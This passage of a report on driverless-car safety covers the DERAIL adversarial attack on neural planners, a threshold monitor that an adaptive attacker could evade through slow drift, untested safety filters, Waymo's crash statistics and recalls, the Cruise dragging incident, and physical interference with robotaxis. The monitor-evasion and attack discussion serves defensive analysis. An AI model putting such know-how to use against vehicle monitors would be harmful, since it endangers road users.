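
S(next) = max(0, S + difference − allowance)

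When S exceeds a threshold, the network takes over. With an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, a steady difference of 0.3 adds 0.2 to S at each step and triggers a takeover on the sixth. A steady difference of 0.1 would never trigger one. An adaptive attacker could therefore try to cause a slow drift within the allowance, but the researchers did not test this.

Taking over was a poor remedy even against fixed errors. In the distance attack, the network prevented nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs. The researchers gave the network accurate sensor data, so these failures came from its driving, not from the attack.

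### A safety filter after the planner

Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a safety filter between the planner and the controls to defend against the DERAIL attack, but they did not test one, and it seems nobody else has published such a test.

A filter with accurate lidar or radar data should reject many of the paths that led to collisions. One that used the planner's own image features might do no better than the collision predictions built into two of the GTRS planners.

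A collision filter would also miss some harmful paths, such as braking hard on an empty road, because they involve no collision. DERAIL's objective rewards abrupt braking as well as driving into obstacles or off the road. On GTRS-Dense, the attack raised the share of paths with harsh acceleration or braking from 0.9% to 43.3%. If the filter braked whenever it rejected a path, an attacker could also stop the car by making the planner repeatedly propose paths that the filter would reject.

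## What the record of driverless cars on public roads shows

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable city streets. But the company has had to recall them several times for breaking traffic rules that their software was designed to follow. Waymo runs a check on every path its driving model proposes, but it has published nothing that shows how many crashes the check prevents.

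### Injury crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes per million miles in which someone was hurt, regardless of fault, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. These rates imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the totals are about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

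Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It takes the human crash rates from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, but it does not adjust for time of day.

Chance has little effect on the main result, since random variation in a count of 183 crashes would put the reduction between about 79% and 85%. The human crash rate is less certain, because Waymo raises it to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74%.

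The reduction also varies by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. If a runtime check often made the cars brake needlessly, some of the resulting crashes would be rear-end crashes. The figures do not show how often another driver hit the Waymo car from behind, but the total number of rear-end injury crashes is about half of what human drivers would have had.

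Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match how police records count vehicles. If a Waymo car stopped abruptly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the comparison would not include that crash.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own estimate of Waymo's crash rate from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) excludes duplicate reports and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small.

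The two estimates for injury crashes agree closely, which makes Waymo's figure more credible, even though both use mileage that Waymo supplied. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because none publishes its driverless mileage.

These results apply mainly to familiar places. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about the freeway driving that led to two of Waymo's recalls.

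### Waymo's check on planned paths

Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo's onboard validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The company calls this layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not simply the kind of small, fully verified component that Sha recommended. It is also unclear how independent the layer is from the driving model. In the design Waymo published in December 2025, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, so the layer may miss the same things the driving model misses unless it has another source of data that Waymo has not described.

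Waymo's low crash rate does not show how much the layer contributes. The driving model alone might have had 200 injury crashes, of which the layer prevented 17, or 2,000, of which it prevented more than 1,800. Either would leave the 183 that occurred. Lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and Waymo's choice of where to operate also affect the total. Waymo could separate the layer's effect from the others by rerunning its recorded drives in simulation with the layer switched off, or by publishing how often the layer rejects a path and what would have happened otherwise.

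### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early. The company explained why in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car forward to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The recall of 3,067 vehicles consisted of a software update, which Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, more than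 three weeks before it filed the recall.

The software had a rule for stopped school buses, but an older rule about blocking priority vehicles overrode it. The older rule had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed the prediction method. This supports Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' warning that a change to driving software can introduce a new failure and make earlier test miles less informative.

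A check that kept the car still while a stop arm was out should have prevented these violations if it detected the arm. The filing does not mention the validation layer, and nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the layer lacked such a rule, allowed an exception when the car was blocking the bus, or misread the scene. The filing also does not specify whether the new prediction method was a trained network.

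Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. NHTSA's 24 November email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) cites 19 documented incidents in the city. The district's count had reached 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB opened its own investigation.

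On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

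The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten buses a month for two months before the update and three a month for nine months afterwards. Then 27 of the 47 incidents, or 57%, would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. The later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem.

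### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has changed its software or operations at least three times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and after each change more cars entered them. The first cases appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six events in which cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to help the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

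Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles and filed the recall on 2 July. It attributed the defect to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A rule against entering closed lanes could correct the wrong priority, but not the failure to recognise the zone unless the rule used other data. The filing does not break down the events by cause.

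The June update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Eight more closed-lane incidents still occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off by cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

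California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Rivers reports that the November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, that Waymo knows of no collisions or injuries from these events, and that it is still working on a permanent remedy. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for each period, so the counts cannot show whether the earlier changes reduced the rate.

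A recall over flooded roads involved a different kind of failure, in which the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that its cars on faster roads may detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. An explicit rule could correct this sort of error. Waymo instead began by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps, as NHTSA noted when it acknowledged the recall. Like the ban on freeway trips, these changes keep cars away from a hazard without requiring them to handle it better.

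### A hidden police officer

Another November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

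Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If the car moved because it no longer detected the officer, it needed to store the instruction, as some production cars do with traffic signs. But an officer's instruction can change within seconds. The car may drive into crossing traffic if it discards the instruction too soon. If it keeps the instruction too long, it may ignore the officer's next signal or wait after the officer has left.

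### Fallbacks that made things worse

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to about 7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. It found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and no longer tracked the pedestrian, whose legs were still partly visible to one of the cameras. Pulling over was meant to reduce the risk by taking the car out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay in place after a similar crash.

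The manoeuvre could have passed a collision check on the path to the kerb, because the pedestrian was under the car, not in front of it. A simpler rule, that the car must stay still after hitting something until a person confirms it is safe to move, would have protected her even if the car had not detected her. The rule would also leave more cars blocking the road after minor scrapes.

Relying on remote staff can also fail. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to continue, and the outage caused so many requests at once that some cars had to wait. The stopped cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended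 its service.

As a hypothetical example of how quickly such a queue can grow, suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If an outage raises requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take 15 minutes to answer. Adding up each car's risk separately would miss this backlog, because the outage makes many cars need help at the same time.

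### Deliberate interference

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attacker making a driverless car in public service crash with a computed pattern or a false sensor signal. Researchers carried out the known attacks on the perception of real cars, such as the stickers on traffic signs and the cardboard around a parked car.

People have interfered with driverless cars in cruder ways. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which made the cars stop and stay put. The protesters needed no knowledge of the software to exploit this cautious response, which was meant to keep people safe.

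The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that the cars would resist one. NHTSA's crash reports cover collisions, so an attack that only made a car brake or stop might never appear in them. Even after a crash, investigators might not recognise a printed pattern as the cause. If nobody has seriously tried to attack these cars, the hundreds of millions of miles they have driven have not tested their defences.
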